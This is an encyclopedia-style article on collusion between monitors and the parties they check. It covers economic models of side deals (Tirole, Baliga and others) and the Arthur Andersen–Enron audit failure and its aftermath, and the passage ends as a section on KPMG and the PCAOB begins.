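# Collusion among nominally adversarial checks

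## What it means for opposed parties to collude

Collusion among nominally adversarial checks is cooperation between parties who are meant to oppose each other, at the expense of the people their opposition was supposed to protect. Shareholders rely on auditors to contradict managers, buyers on rival sellers to undercut one another, citizens on legislatures to resist presidents, and defendants on their lawyers to fight prosecutors. Developers of AI systems have begun to do the same by having one program grade or watch another. All these arrangements can fail when the opponents discover that they do better by going easy on each other. Economists have had a formal account of the problem since 1986, when Jean Tirole published *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, a paper about collusion inside organisations.

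### Principal, monitor and agent

A train company cannot see which passengers have paid, so it sends an inspector down the carriages. He finds a woman without a ticket, who owes a fine of 100. She offers him 70 to keep walking. If he takes it, she saves 30, he gains 70 and the company loses the fine. Over time it also loses the fares of everyone who hears that the inspector takes bribes. Cont's *Monitoring with Collusion and the Value of Information* lists the free-rider who bribes an inspector as a common example of collusion, along with auditors who side with employees against a company's owners.

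The company here is the *principal*, the party the arrangement should serve. The passenger is the *agent*, the party under scrutiny, and the inspector is the *monitor*, who observes the agent and reports to the principal. A *check* is any person, body or system whose task is to oppose, test or report on another for the benefit of a third party. The term covers monitors and also rival firms, which report to nobody but restrain each other by competing for the same customers.

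Principals use opposition because they lack the time or the knowledge to watch for themselves. The train company lacks time, but lack of knowledge is usually the harder problem, since most shareholders could not make sense of a company's ledgers even if they had them. The Nobel Prize committee's background paper (2014) on Tirole's work describes a government that wants to buy something from a firm whose costs it does not know. A firm with low costs can always claim that conditions are unfavourable, collect a price fit for a high-cost firm and keep the difference, which economists call an *information rent*. The government could eliminate the rent by reimbursing whatever the firm spends, but then the firm's manager would have no reason to economise. Anything that reduces the government's uncertainty eases this dilemma. The committee names auctions, in which firms compete for the contract,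 and comparisons with similar firms, both of which use one firm to learn about another.

A monitor gives the principal the same knowledge more directly. Opposition has the further advantage that she does not have to trust anyone very much. She only has to believe that the two parties want different things. The payment of 70 between the passenger and the inspector makes that belief false.

### What counts as collusion

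*Collusion* here means that opposed parties adjust their conduct to one another so that the opposition the principal relies on fails. They do this through a *side deal*, which is an understanding between monitor and agent, or between rivals, that the principal did not authorise. It may be unspoken and may involve no money. Economic models usually define collusion more narrowly. *Monitoring and Collusion with “Soft” Information* (Baliga, 1999) takes it to mean that monitor and agent can coordinate what they tell the principal and can also pay each other. That definition fits the train inspector well enough, but it leaves out much of the collusion that rests on unspoken understandings.

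In *tacit collusion*, parties watch and respond to each other's conduct without any agreement. Two petrol stations on the same road can keep prices high for years this way, because each knows that the other would quickly match a cut. Awaya and Krishna (2014), in *On Tacit versus Explicit Collusion*, point out that antitrust law sharply distinguishes tacit from explicit collusion, but the theory of repeated games, the mathematics economists normally use to study collusion, does not. They studied firms that can see neither their rivals' prices nor their sales, and found that under some conditions explicit colluders come close to a monopolist's profits while tacit colluders always fall short. An agreement can therefore raise colluders' profits, though buyers may suffer even without one.

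Several other failures look like collusion from where the principal stands, because they all end in the same clean report. One is *capture*, a lasting shift of a monitor toward the interests or outlook of those it monitors. An inspector who has worked one commuter line for ten years may come to think the fares unjust and stop asking the regulars for tickets, though no regular has ever offered him anything. (Economists often use the word for any regulator that sides with its industry, bribes included. The narrower sense is more useful, since a captured monitor will go on being lenient after the favours stop.)

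*Correlated error* involves no adjustment. The parties fail together because they share information, training or assumptions. For example, two inspectors who trained with the same out-of-date handbook will both accept the same forged pass. Their company needs a second inspector with a different handbook, because raising the current inspectors' pay or penalties would not help.

An agent can also fool an honest monitor. Conversable Economist's *The Nobel Prize to Jean Tirole* (2014) describes a regulator that caps a firm's prices based on its costs. The firm has reason to exaggerate those costs until the regulator sets the cap, then slash them, take high profits for a few years, and claim high costs again when the cap comes up for renewal. Both the regulator and the customers are victims of this deception.

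Finally, the principal would want some kinds of cooperation between monitor and agent. If the ticket machine at a country station has broken, an inspector who lets a passenger pay at her destination serves the company better than one who fines her. Angelucci and Russo (2012), in *Moral Hazard in Hierarchies and Soft Information*, say that a supervisor who treats a subordinate fairly when toughness would be more profitable is cooperating with the subordinate, and that the organisation benefits. They also separate collusion from *extortion*, in which a monitor threatens a false accusation unless the agent pays. Both involve a payment from agent to monitor, but collusion makes an idle worker share the gains of idleness, while extortion makes even a hard-working one pay, which may weaken her incentive to work hard.

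A rough test for doubtful cases is whether one party would change its conduct if the other stopped accommodating it. If so, the two are adjusting to each other and may be colluding. The two inspectors with the bad handbook don't meet this test, because each would carry on as before.

### Tirole's model

In a manufacturing company, for example, head office is the principal, the manager of one plant is the agent, and an internal auditor is the monitor. The plant's output depends on the manager's effort and on conditions such as the state of the machines or the quality of the raw material. The manager knows the conditions before she decides how hard to work. Head office sees only the output, so it cannot tell a diligent manager in a bad year from a lazy one in a good year. In a good year, the manager can therefore hit a bad-year target without much effort, and the slack she enjoys is her information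 rent.

In Tirole's model, head office sends in an auditor, who sometimes finds proof of what conditions were like and sometimes finds nothing. The model depends on the assumption that he can hide proof but cannot invent it. Cont calls such evidence "hard and non-forgeable". A dated log from the machine shop might be an example. The auditor can lie only by hiding a log he has found and reporting that he found nothing.

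Collusion is a problem only when conditions were good and the auditor's log proves it, because the manager would then pay him to hide the log. If the log proves that conditions were bad, she wants head office to see it, since it excuses her poor output. If the auditor has no proof either way, he has nothing to sell. An auditor who is open to bribes therefore reports evidence that helps the manager and withholds evidence that hurts her. He becomes her advocate, though the only false thing he tells head office is that he found nothing.

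If the auditor were incorruptible, a flat salary would be the sensible choice, because he dislikes an uncertain income and head office would have to compensate him for any swings in it. But an auditor on a flat salary loses no pay by staying silent, so, leaving aside his conscience and the chance of discovery, the smallest favour is enough to bribe him. Head office can prevent this by paying him extra for the findings that the agent most wants hidden, at least as much as the agent would give him to hide them. In the contract that Cont derives for this kind of evidence, the monitor is paid only when he reports that a highly productive agent is highly productive.

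Such a bonus costs head office money even if no one ever offers a bribe, and the amount depends on the monitor's attitude to risk. The abstract of *Risk averse supervisors and the efficiency of collusion* restates Tirole's two extremes. Preventing collusion costs nothing if the monitor is risk-neutral, meaning he cares only about his average income, and is impossible if he is infinitely risk-averse. A risk-neutral auditor will accept a lower basic salary in exchange for an occasional bonus of the same average value, so head office's wage bill doesn't change. Real auditors fall between the extremes and want a premium for accepting an uncertain income.

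Head office can also use a second instrument, which is to reduce what the manager gains from silence. It demands less output from a manager who claims conditions are bad and pays him correspondingly less, which makes the claim less attractive when conditions are good. The drawback is lost production in years that really are bad. Cont finds that when the monitor's information is unreliable enough, the principal does best to use this instrument alone and pay no bonus.

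Under Tirole's *equivalence principle*, a contract that leaves no side deal worth making can achieve whatever the principal could achieve by tolerating side deals. Suppose head office can foresee that the manager will pay the auditor 70 to hide the log. It can then write the result of that bargain into its own contracts, paying the auditor 70 more and the manager 70 less when conditions were good, so the two have nothing left to arrange. Economists looking for the best possible contract can therefore consider only contracts that give nobody a reason to make a side deal.

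This does not mean that collusion is harmless or rare. To prevent it, the principal has to pay bonuses and accept lost output. She also has to know what the parties could trade, which an actual head office seldom does. The monitors' honesty matters too. If nine auditors in ten would never sell a report, and head office cannot identify the tenth, paying the bonus to all ten may cost more than the occasional concealed log. An organisation in that position might reasonably tolerate some collusion, and the equivalence would no longer hold.

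### Favours that are not money

No court will enforce a side deal. Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort (2003), in *Collusion, Delegation and Supervision with Soft Information*, note that the literature after Tirole has relied on trust, reciprocity and repeated relationships to explain why parties keep such deals. People who meet every working day have all of these. They mostly exchange things that are part of ordinary working life, a point for which Tirole drew on sociologists who had spent time in factories.

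*Men Who Manage* (1959), by Melville Dalton, is the richest of these studies. It reports, in a passage Cont reproduces, that safety and health inspectors usually telephoned before they visited so that they would not come across anything they would feel obliged to report. No money changed hands and nobody lied, but the plant got a warning and the inspector avoided the quarrel that a bad report would have started. This collusion happens earlier than in Tirole's model, where the auditor hides proof he already has, whereas the inspector who telephones avoids finding any. A bonus for handing over proof helps by giving the inspector a reason to look, but it has to outweigh both the trouble of looking and the value of the plant's goodwill. It might work better not to let the inspector choose the date of the visit.

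Baliga draws on other pages of Dalton. At what Dalton called the Milo Fractionating Plant, the solution in a series of vats was about three times too strong and some ten degrees too hot, and it flowed at double the expected rate. The chemists took samples every day at the proper times but pencilled in results that met the laboratory's ideal, a practice that Dalton reports as "graphite analysis". Elsewhere in the plant, managers had learnt that their future depended on a good cost record, so they understated some costs and inflated others through invented employees and overpriced equipment.

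Money does change hands sometimes. Angelucci and Russo quote Joseph Wells, chairman of the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, on a supervisor who demanded money from workers but compensated them in kind, by giving them the better jobs. The workers claimed overtime they had not worked, the supervisor signed the time cards, and the workers gave him the extra wages.

The most common favour may be a job or a good reference that nobody has promised. A monitor who hopes to work for the people he monitors, or for someone who will ask their opinion of him, has a reason to be tactful that leaves no payment for an investigator to find. Chiou modelled monitors with career concerns and found that these concerns can make collusion worse. In that model, the principal's best response is to withhold part of the monitor's record from his future employer, so that he has less to gain by managing that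 record.

Colluders lose value when they pay each other with favours in kind, and this loss matters for the principal. A better shift or a free lunch usually costs the giver more than it is worth to the recipient, who would have preferred the cash.

### The arithmetic of a side deal

Suppose concealment saves the agent 100. The principal discovers one concealment in five, and the monitor then loses 300 in fines, wages or reputation. The monitor therefore loses a fifth of 300, or 60, on average by staying silent. He will refuse any favour worth less than that to him, and the agent will refuse to give more than 100. Any favour worth between 60 and 100 leaves both better off, and they divide the gain of 40 between them.

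A side deal is generally possible when the agent's gain is larger than the monitor's loss if the deal is detected, multiplied by the chance of detection.

| Change to the starting case | Least the monitor will take | Most the agent will give | Room for a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 100 | 40 |
| Detection rises to one in three | 100 | 100 | none |
| Detection falls to one in ten | 30 | 100 | 70 |
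| Monitor's loss rises to 500 | 100 | 100 | none |
| Agent's gain falls to 50 | 60 | 50 | none |
| Agent's gain rises to 1,000 | 60 | 1,000 | 940 |
| Principal pays 50 for proof | 110 | 100 | none |

The row with the gain of 1,000 is the most worrying. To close that gap by punishment alone, with detection still at one in five, the principal would have to impose a penalty of 5,000 on the monitor. A ticket inspector does not have 5,000 to lose. The agent's stake can grow with the size of the fraud, but the monitor can lose no more than his savings, his job and perhaps his liberty. An arrangement that works well against small offences can therefore be useless against large ones, which the principal presumably cares about most.

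The calculation also depends on the monitor's beliefs. If he thinks the principal finds out one time in twenty, he will settle for 15, whatever the true rate. The table also treats each deal as a single event. When the same two parties deal month after month, a monitor who reports the agent today gives up every later favour too. Repeated dealing can also sustain collusion between rivals, as it did in the lysine cartel.

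A better job gives the monitor more to lose. Becker and Stigler (1974) applied this idea to police and other enforcers in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*. In their model, as summarised in *Becker Stigler (1974)* (2016), a government sets wages over two periods to deter an official who can gain from a bribe and may be caught. If the bribe is worth 80 to him and the chance of being caught is one in five, the job has to be worth 400 more to him than whatever he would do after dismissal. Becker and Stigler suggest that the government can recover this expense by charging an entrance fee for the post. Other remedies aim to make detection more likely. Under a *leniency programme*, which spares or rewards the first colluder to confess, each party might expose the other. A further approach targets the favours themselves by changing how monitors get their work and pay,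 as an experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat did.

The same calculation can account for the value lost in favours. If a favour that costs the agent 100 is worth only 80 to the monitor, the agent has to spend 75 to give the monitor 60 in value, and the room for a deal shrinks from 40 to 25. If more than two-fifths of the value is lost, no deal is possible.

In 1992 Tirole built a simpler model around this leak, which Baliga sets out. It has no detection or penalties, so the principal relies wholly on rewards. An invented example shows what that costs. Head office wants a part that is worth 400 to it. A plant can make the part for 100 or 200, with equal probability, and only the plant knows which. Head office does best to offer 200, which guarantees it the part. It then hires a monitor, who finds proof of low costs in 60 per cent of the cases where costs are low. When he produces the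 proof, head office pays the plant only 100. If the monitor is honest and works for nothing, the average price falls from 200 to 170.

If the monitor can be bribed, the plant would give up to 100 to suppress the proof, of which 80 would reach him. Head office must match the 80, which brings its average cost to 194. The threat of a bribe therefore removes 24 of the 30 that monitoring could have saved. That is four-fifths, exactly the share of each favour that reaches the monitor. If favours passed without any loss, the monitor would save head office nothing. No bribe takes place in any of these cases, so a principal who looked for evidence of corruption in her organisation would find none, even though the threat of it was raising her costs.

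### Reports that nobody can verify

Much of what monitors report has no record behind it, as when a supervisor says that a worker is not trying or an auditor thinks a debt is doubtful. Economists call such information *soft*. In a 1986 line that Cont quotes, Tirole wrote that if supervisor and agent collude, "soft information becomes useless". Paying the monitor for unwelcome findings works only if he cannot invent them. If he can say anything, he will report good conditions whenever head office offers a bonus for doing so. Without the bonus, the agent can buy his silence again. Monitor and agent will agree on whichever story brings them the most money between them, whether or not it is true.

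But firms use unverifiable reports all the time, as Angelucci and Russo stress. Either many employers are wasting their money or the theory is incomplete.

Baliga proposes asking the agent as well. The agent knows everything the monitor knows, so the principal can compare their reports. In the plant example, head office has the plant and the monitor state at the same time either that costs are low or that there is nothing to report. If both say costs are low, the plant gets 100 for the part and the monitor gets 80. If both say there is nothing to report, the plant gets 200 and the monitor gets nothing. If they disagree, neither gets anything.

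The plant and the monitor might be tempted by two lies. In the first, both know that costs are low but claim there is nothing to report. The plant would gain 100 and the monitor would lose 80. Because a fifth of any bribe leaks away, the plant would have to spend the whole 100 to compensate him, and would end up no better off. In the second, the monitor has found nothing but wants the bonus. He needs the plant to declare low costs, which would leave it 100 worse off, and he has only 80 to offer. Telling the truth is therefore stable, and the average cost to head office is 194, the same as with proof. Baliga also deals with a temptation for head office. If nobody gets paid when the reports differ, head office has a motive to bribe one party to contradict the other. Baliga removes that motive by making head office forfeit a large sum whenever the reports differ.

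This is ingenious, but it proves slightly less than it seems to. Angelucci and Russo accurately describe it as showing that an equilibrium with this property exists, and there can be others. If the monitor expects the plant to say "nothing to report" whatever the truth, he earns zero whether he speaks up or keeps quiet, so joint silence can persist with no payment to sustain it. The scheme also needs the leak, as the version with proof did. It also assumes that the monitor is never mistaken, since in Baliga's model he either learns the truth or learns nothing. When Cont allowed for mistakes, and for effort that changes with the contract, soft reports became worth less to the principal than proof that the monitor can hide but not forge, and worth the same as evidence that he can forge with the agent's help. Tirole's verdict survived only where favours pass without loss, or where they leak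 value but the monitor's information is very poor.

Faure-Grimaud and colleagues found that a monitor's uncertainty about the agent's costs can also hinder collusion, even when the two can exchange favours efficiently. Their monitor knows more about those costs than the principal does, but he has to name a price for his help without knowing exactly what it is worth to the agent. Because he wants as much as he can get, he proposes terms under which the two forgo some lies that would have profited them both. The principal can exploit this when she writes the contract. Soft reports therefore have value even though the monitor and agent are free to collude and the model lets them make binding bargains, which real colluders can't.

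A strange consequence follows for anyone choosing a monitor. One who knows nothing is useless, of course. But one who knows the agent's costs exactly is useless too, since he can strike a perfect bargain, and monitor and agent then behave as if they were a single person. The best-placed monitor knows a good deal about the agent and still has some guessing to do. (The same paper contains an "Equivalence Principle" of its own, unrelated to Tirole's. It states that the principal does equally well whether she contracts with both parties or contracts only with the monitor and lets him hire the agent.)

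Timing also matters, according to Angelucci and Russo. They compared a monitor who arrives before an agent chooses how hard to work with an auditor who arrives afterwards. The two are equally useful when their reports can be verified, but only the monitor is worth having when the reports can't be verified. The principal can promise both the monitor and the agent a reward if the project visibly succeeds, which gives the monitor his own reason to want the agent to work hard. He does best by promising to treat her fairly and keeping his word. The auditor arrives too late to affect the outcome, so he has no such stake in it and gives whichever report pays him best.

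## Arthur Andersen and Enron

Enron, an energy-trading company in Houston, was the seventh-largest public company in the United States when it filed for bankruptcy on 2 December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved its accounts every year. Andersen was one of five firms that audited nearly all large American companies, and it stopped auditing public companies within nine months of the bankruptcy. The case has become the standard example of a monitor being lenient with the party that pays it, although Enron also seems to have deceived Andersen on at least one important matter.

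### The auditor's job and its pay

A public company's managers write its accounts, and they have reasons to make themselves look good. Federal securities law therefore requires an independent accountant to examine the accounts and give an opinion on whether they fairly present the company's position. The shareholders and lenders who rely on that opinion are the principal, the managers are the agent, and the auditor is the monitor. While Congress was debating reform in 2002, auditors had to follow generally accepted auditing standards and answered to government agencies and professional bodies (Congressional Research Service, 2002).

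Enron paid Andersen, though, not the shareholders. In 2000 it paid about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, or a million dollars a week. The other work included consulting and internal auditing, so Andersen was partly checking its own work. The most detailed account of the relationship is the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002).

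A committee of Enron's directors was supposed to keep the auditor independent. None of the members interviewed by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations had ever telephoned Andersen. Senator Susan Collins asked the committee's former chairman, Robert Jaedicke, whether he had ever known auditors to admit that they were too close to management. He said no and added, "They would not last very long if they did that."

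### Raptor I

Enron owned stakes in other companies, many of them young and risky. It revalued the stakes every quarter and recorded any rise as profit and any fall as a loss. By late 1999 the stakes had gained a great deal, and Enron's managers wanted to protect the gains. Normally a company does this by paying an outsider to bear any future loss, which is called a hedge. But these stakes were too large and too hard to sell to hedge in the ordinary way, so Enron created an entity to act as the outsider.

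The accounting rules allowed this within limits. A company could treat a *special purpose entity*, a separate business set up for one job, as an outsider if an independent owner controlled it and kept an investment worth at least 3 per cent of the entity's assets at risk throughout. In April 2000 Enron set up an entity called Talon, the core of a scheme called Raptor I. The independent owner was LJM2, a partnership run by Enron's chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow.

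*Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002), an inquiry for Enron's board, traces the payments between Enron, LJM2 and Talon. LJM2 put $30 million in cash into Talon, and Enron put in its own shares and contracts for more of them, together worth about $537 million. Enron then paid Talon $41 million for the right to sell it Enron shares at $57.50 each. The shares were trading at $68, so Enron was betting that its own share price would fall sharply. Talon passed the $41 million on to LJM2, which therefore recovered its $30 million and made $11 million more before Talon had hedged anything. For accounting purposes the payment counted as income on LJM2's investment rather than repayment of it, so on paper the $30 million was still at risk, but Fastow told his investors that they had already got their capital back.

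Talon could now start "hedging" Enron's investments. It promised to cover any losses on a group of them with a nominal value of about $734 million. If one fell by $100 million, Enron would record the loss and a matching claim on Talon, so its profit would not change. But Talon could pay large claims only out of Enron's own shares, so Enron was in effect insuring itself against those losses.

Enron and Talon agreed many of the hedges in mid-September 2000 but dated them 3 August, when shares in one of the hedged investments, Avici Systems, had peaked at $162.50. By the end of September they had fallen to $95. The earlier date let Enron offset nearly $75 million of losses, although Powers and colleagues found no direct evidence of why that date was chosen.

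An auditor should have stopped the Raptor scheme at the outset. The supposedly independent owner answered to Enron's finance chief and had little to lose once it had received the $41 million. The scheme also had roughly the effect of counting a rise in the value of Enron's own shares as income, which a company may do only in limited circumstances. Andersen's accountants instead helped to design it, billing about $335,000 for work on creating the four Raptors, and Enron's chief accounting officer told directors that Andersen was "comfortable". Over the five quarters to September 2001, Enron reported pre-tax earnings of $1.5 billion before the cost of closing the Raptors. Without income from them, the figure would have been $429 million.

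The scheme failed when Enron's shares and its investments fell at the same time. Enron closed the Raptors in the autumn of 2001 at a cost of $710 million before tax. It also cut shareholders' equity by $1.2 billion, mostly because Andersen had decided that the earlier accounting for the shares was wrong.

### Doubts inside Andersen

Andersen's partners had seen much of the danger. Benjamin Neuhausen belonged to the firm's Professional Standards Group, which advised its auditors on difficult questions. In May 1999 he wrote to David Duncan, who led the Enron audit, that having a chief financial officer run a partnership that traded with his own company meant "Conflicts galore", and he wondered why any director would approve it. Duncan replied that he "really couldn't agree more", but that he had made the board's approval a condition. The directors approved the first partnership at a one-hour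 telephone meeting that also dealt with a stock split and a new corporate jet. They later said that they had relied on Andersen, so Duncan and the directors had each treated the other's approval as a safeguard.

Andersen gave Enron's directors some warning. At a meeting in February 1999 it rated several of the company's accounting practices as high risk, and Duncan's notes for the meeting describe many of them as ones that "push limits". It gave similar briefings once or twice a year. Jaedicke remembered hearing about complex transactions, but said that when the committee asked Andersen how it felt about them, it usually said it was comfortable. Shareholders, who saw only a clean opinion, got no warning.

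On 5 February 2001, fourteen senior Andersen partners met to decide whether to keep Enron as a client. One of them, Michael Jones, summarised the meeting in an email the next day. They had discussed Fastow's conflicts of interest and how much he earned from the partnerships. They had also discussed Enron's practice of booking expected future profits at once, which someone called "intelligent gambling". They decided to keep the client, reasoning that Andersen had suitable people and procedures to manage the risk. According to Fox News (2002), they estimated that fees from Enron could reach $100 million a year. Powers and colleagues report that a week later Duncan told the directors that Andersen had reviewed the disclosures about the partnerships and would issue an unqualified opinion.

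Carl Bass, another member of the Professional Standards Group, was the most persistent dissenter. The Los Angeles Times' *Auditor Complained About Enron in 1999* traces his objections to 1999. In 2000 he questioned a $50 million gain that Enron wanted to report on a video-on-demand venture with Blockbuster. He and his colleagues also advised against letting successful Raptors cover the losses of failing ones. According to Fox News, Neuhausen later testified that Duncan's team disregarded this advice. Bass testified that he had already lost one Enron assignment in 1999 because the company found him "too rule-oriented".

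Enron complained about Carl Bass again. Handwritten notes by an Andersen executive, quoted by Fox News, include the line "Client sees need to replace Carl". In March 2001, shortly after Andersen's chief executive visited Enron, the firm took Bass off Enron matters. Enron's directors told Senate investigators they had known nothing about it. An agent that can choose which of the monitor's staff review its work can get a lenient review without bribing anyone.

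### The Powers report and Andersen's reply

Powers and colleagues published their findings in early February 2002. They put most of the blame on Enron's managers and some on its board. But they also found that Andersen had failed to meet its professional responsibilities in the audits and to tell the board about its concerns over the controls on Fastow's partnerships. They acknowledged that they could not compel anyone to speak, that they saw only some of Andersen's working papers, and that one of the three, Herbert Winokur, had chaired the finance committee that approved the deals. Winokur took no part in judging the board.

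Andersen (2002) dismissed the report as "nothing more than a self-review" meant to protect Enron's leadership. The firm argued that bad business decisions, approved by the board, had destroyed Enron. It admitted one error of judgement, over an entity belonging to an earlier Fastow partnership, and denied that it had refused to cooperate with the inquiry. It also claimed that Enron had withheld critical information from it.

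That last claim has some support. In 1997 an entity called Chewco borrowed and invested $383 million, and it needed about $11.5 million of outside money to meet the 3 per cent rule. Barclays Bank supplied $11.4 million but required $6.6 million in cash as security, so most of its money was not at risk. Andersen's chief executive testified that nobody had told the firm about the cash. An internal memo by Thomas Bauer, an Andersen auditor, supports his testimony. According to the memo, as described in the Los Angeles Times (2002), the auditors first saw the relevant documents in November 2001, and Enron's lawyers then spent two days trying to persuade them that the papers did not matter much. Andersen's working papers show that it had traced a larger payment from which the cash came, so it may have missed a clue. Powers and colleagues could neither confirm nor disprove Andersen's account.

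Chewco was probably a case of an agent, Enron, fooling a somewhat careless monitor, Andersen. The Raptors were different because Andersen had worked on their design. "Collusion" fits them fairly well, although nobody has produced an agreement to mislead shareholders. Enron paid Andersen fees and complained about auditors who resisted, and Andersen adjusted its advice and staffing.

### The shredding and the trial

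Andersen collapsed because its staff destroyed Enron documents after the fraud came to light. *Andersen's Fall from Grace* (Brickey, 2003) gives the dates. On 17 October 2001 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, told Enron that it had opened an inquiry. Enron told Andersen's audit team two days later. On 23 October the team began destroying Enron documents on a large scale, and it continued until 9 November, the day after the SEC served Andersen with a subpoena. Andersen reported the destruction to the authorities in January 2002 and was charged with obstructing justice in March.

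Prosecutors argued that Andersen knew how important the documents were. An SEC (2002) memo shows that they wanted an official to testify that the firm had learned the importance of such documents from two earlier investigations, into its clients Waste Management and Sunbeam. In June 2002 a jury convicted the firm. Andersen gave up auditing public companies at the end of August, and its American workforce fell from 28,000 to fewer than 3,000.

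In May 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* because of flawed jury instructions. The statute made it a crime to "knowingly" and "corruptly" persuade others to withhold or destroy documents. The trial judge's instructions let the jury convict even if Andersen's people honestly believed they were acting lawfully, and did not require a link to any particular proceeding that Andersen's people had in mind. The Court did not find the firm innocent or rule on the quality of its audits, which were never the subject of the charge. The government chose not to retry the case, and by then Andersen no longer had an auditing business.

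### Would a firm risk its name for one client?

Before Enron, many economists and judges thought that auditors would hardly ever collude with their clients. Judge Frank Easterbrook argued in *DiLeo v. Ernst & Young* (1990) that an accountant's most valuable possession is a reputation for honesty, and that a couple of years' fees from one client could not make up for losing it. Andersen had revenues of about $9.3 billion in 2001 and audited some 2,300 public companies. The $52 million it received from Enron was little more than half of 1 per cent of those revenues, and even $100 million would have been about 1 per cent. With so small a share of revenue at stake, going easy on Enron looks irrational.

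John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, replied in *Understanding Enron* (2002) that the firm's interests differed from those of the partner in charge. Duncan had only one client. If a lax audit has a one-in-ten chance of costing a firm $1.5 billion, and 1,500 partners share the loss equally, the expected cost is $150 million to the firm but only $100,000 to the partner who makes the decision. Losing his only client might cost him far more. A monitor in this position has a small expected loss from a side deal because his colleagues bear nearly all of it.

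Coffee also argued that the risks had fallen during the 1990s. In 1994 the Supreme Court barred private investors from suing those who merely aid a securities fraud, and a year later Congress made other investor lawsuits harder. Meanwhile, consulting had given clients a discreet way to punish an auditor. A company that dismisses its auditor has to disclose this, which alarms investors, but it can cancel a consulting contract without telling anybody.

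Andersen's history suggests that its reputation was harder to lose than Easterbrook supposed. In June 2001 it settled SEC charges of fraud over its audits of Waste Management, whose restatement of $1.43 billion was then the largest on record. The fine was $7 million, or about seven weeks of the fees Enron paid it. According to Brickey, Andersen had by then promoted one of the partners the SEC suspended, and that partner wrote the document policy at the centre of the Enron shredding. Andersen had also paid $110 million in a settlement over Sunbeam, and its clients stayed through both settlements.

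Coffee's account explains Duncan better than it explains the meeting of February 2001, where the risks were discussed by fourteen senior partners whose livelihoods did not all depend on Enron. Perhaps they thought disaster was unlikely. Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore suggested a reason why they might have in *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002). They gave professional auditors ambiguous accounting cases and told some to imagine that the company had hired them, and others that an outside party had. Those who imagined working for the company were about 30 per cent more likely to find its accounts acceptable, though nobody had offered them anything. If most lax audits happen this way, heavier penalties for corrupt auditors will do little to prevent them, since few of those at fault think of themselves as corrupt.

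Broader evidence does not settle the argument. Reynolds and Francis (2000), in *Does Size Matter?*, found that local offices of the big firms seemed to be stricter with clients that provided more of their income, presumably because a failure would hurt the office more. Chaney and Philipich (2002), in *Shredded Reputation*, found that the shares of Andersen's other clients fell in the three days after it admitted the shredding, and that those of the Houston office's clients fell furthest. This suggests that investors cared about an auditor's reputation. But Nelson, Price and Rountree (2008) attributed much of the fall to other news in those days, including news that affected energy companies.

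Andersen was not clearly worse than its rivals, either. *Was Arthur Andersen Different?* (Eisenberg and Macey, 2004) compared about 1,000 large companies from 1997 to 2001 and found no significant difference in how often clients of Andersen and of the other big firms had to restate their accounts. But restatements only reveal errors that someone finds. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) used Andersen's collapse to estimate how much fraud goes undetected, since the firm's former clients then had new auditors and many more people looking at their books. It concluded that in normal times only about a third of corporate frauds come to light.

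### Do consulting fees buy leniency?

In 2001, American companies began to disclose what they paid their auditors for other services, so researchers could test the suspicion, made popular by Enron, that these payments compromised audits. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002), in *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management*, collected 3,074 companies' disclosures from that year. Companies that bought more non-audit services from their auditors had larger *discretionary accruals*, the part of reported profit that comes from managers' estimates and that a company's ordinary business doesn't explain. They were also more likely to only just meet or beat analysts' forecasts. Companies that paid higher audit fees had smaller discretionary accruals and were less likely to narrowly meet or beat forecasts.

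In *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) instead measured independence by auditors' willingness to issue *going-concern* opinions. An auditor must issue one when it seriously doubts that a client will survive the coming year, and clients dread these opinions because they deter lenders. Among 1,158 financially distressed companies, 96 of which received such an opinion for the first time, they found no significant link between non-audit fees and the auditor's willingness to issue one. They concluded that fear of lawsuits and lost reputation outweighed the fees.

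Both results could be right. Auditors face the most danger from lawsuits when a client is about to fail, so they may be strict about going-concern warnings but lenient about the estimates of a company that seems healthy, as Enron did in 2000. Frankel and colleagues' result is also less certain. Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003) examined 3,170 companies and found that the link between consulting and accruals that raise profits disappeared once they controlled for each company's performance. Fast-growing companies buy more consulting and also have unusual accruals, whether or not their auditors are lenient.

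None of these studies can show what would happen if auditors did not depend on their clients at all, because every company in them chose its auditor and paid the audit fee. Enron's $25 million audit fee might have been enough to make Andersen reluctant to challenge the company. A cleaner test would assign auditors at random, as an experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat did.

### What Sarbanes-Oxley changed

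Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act without waiting for the research. The Act became law on 30 July 2002, and most of its main provisions correspond to something that had gone wrong at Enron.

| Provision | Incentive it changed |
|---|---|
| Auditors may not sell audit clients most kinds of consulting, including internal audit | Clients lose a reward that they could withdraw without publicity |
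| A committee of independent directors hires, pays and oversees the auditor | Managers can no longer dismiss an auditor who resists them |
| The lead partner must leave an account after five years | A partner's whole career no longer depends on one client |
| Members of an audit team must wait a year before taking a top finance job at the client | An unspoken job offer is worth less |
| Chief executives and finance chiefs certify the accounts, and face up to 20 years in prison for wilfully false certificates | Managers have more to lose from concealment |
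| Managers assess the company's financial controls, and auditors of larger companies report on them | Weak controls are harder to keep quiet about |
| Employees who report fraud gain legal protection | More people can safely expose a side deal |
| Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation carries up to 20 years, even if the investigation has not begun | Shredding early no longer offers a defence |
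| A new regulator inspects audit firms | A lenient auditor is more likely to be caught |

Under the Act, companies still choose and pay their auditors, although directors now do this instead of managers. In 2011 the regulator suggested that it might require companies to change audit firms periodically, but it dropped the idea after strong opposition from business and the House of Representatives.

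Andersen's collapse also made it harder to prosecute another large audit firm. Four large firms remained, and the loss of another would have left many multinationals with hardly any choice of auditor. When KPMG, one of the four, admitted in 2005 to selling fraudulent tax shelters, prosecutors accepted $456 million and a promise of reform instead of taking the firm to trial.

### KPMG and the stolen inspection lists

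The new regulator was the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, or PCAOB. Every year it picks a sample of each large firm's audits and reads the files. If a firm does not know which files the inspectors will pick, it has to take care with all of them.

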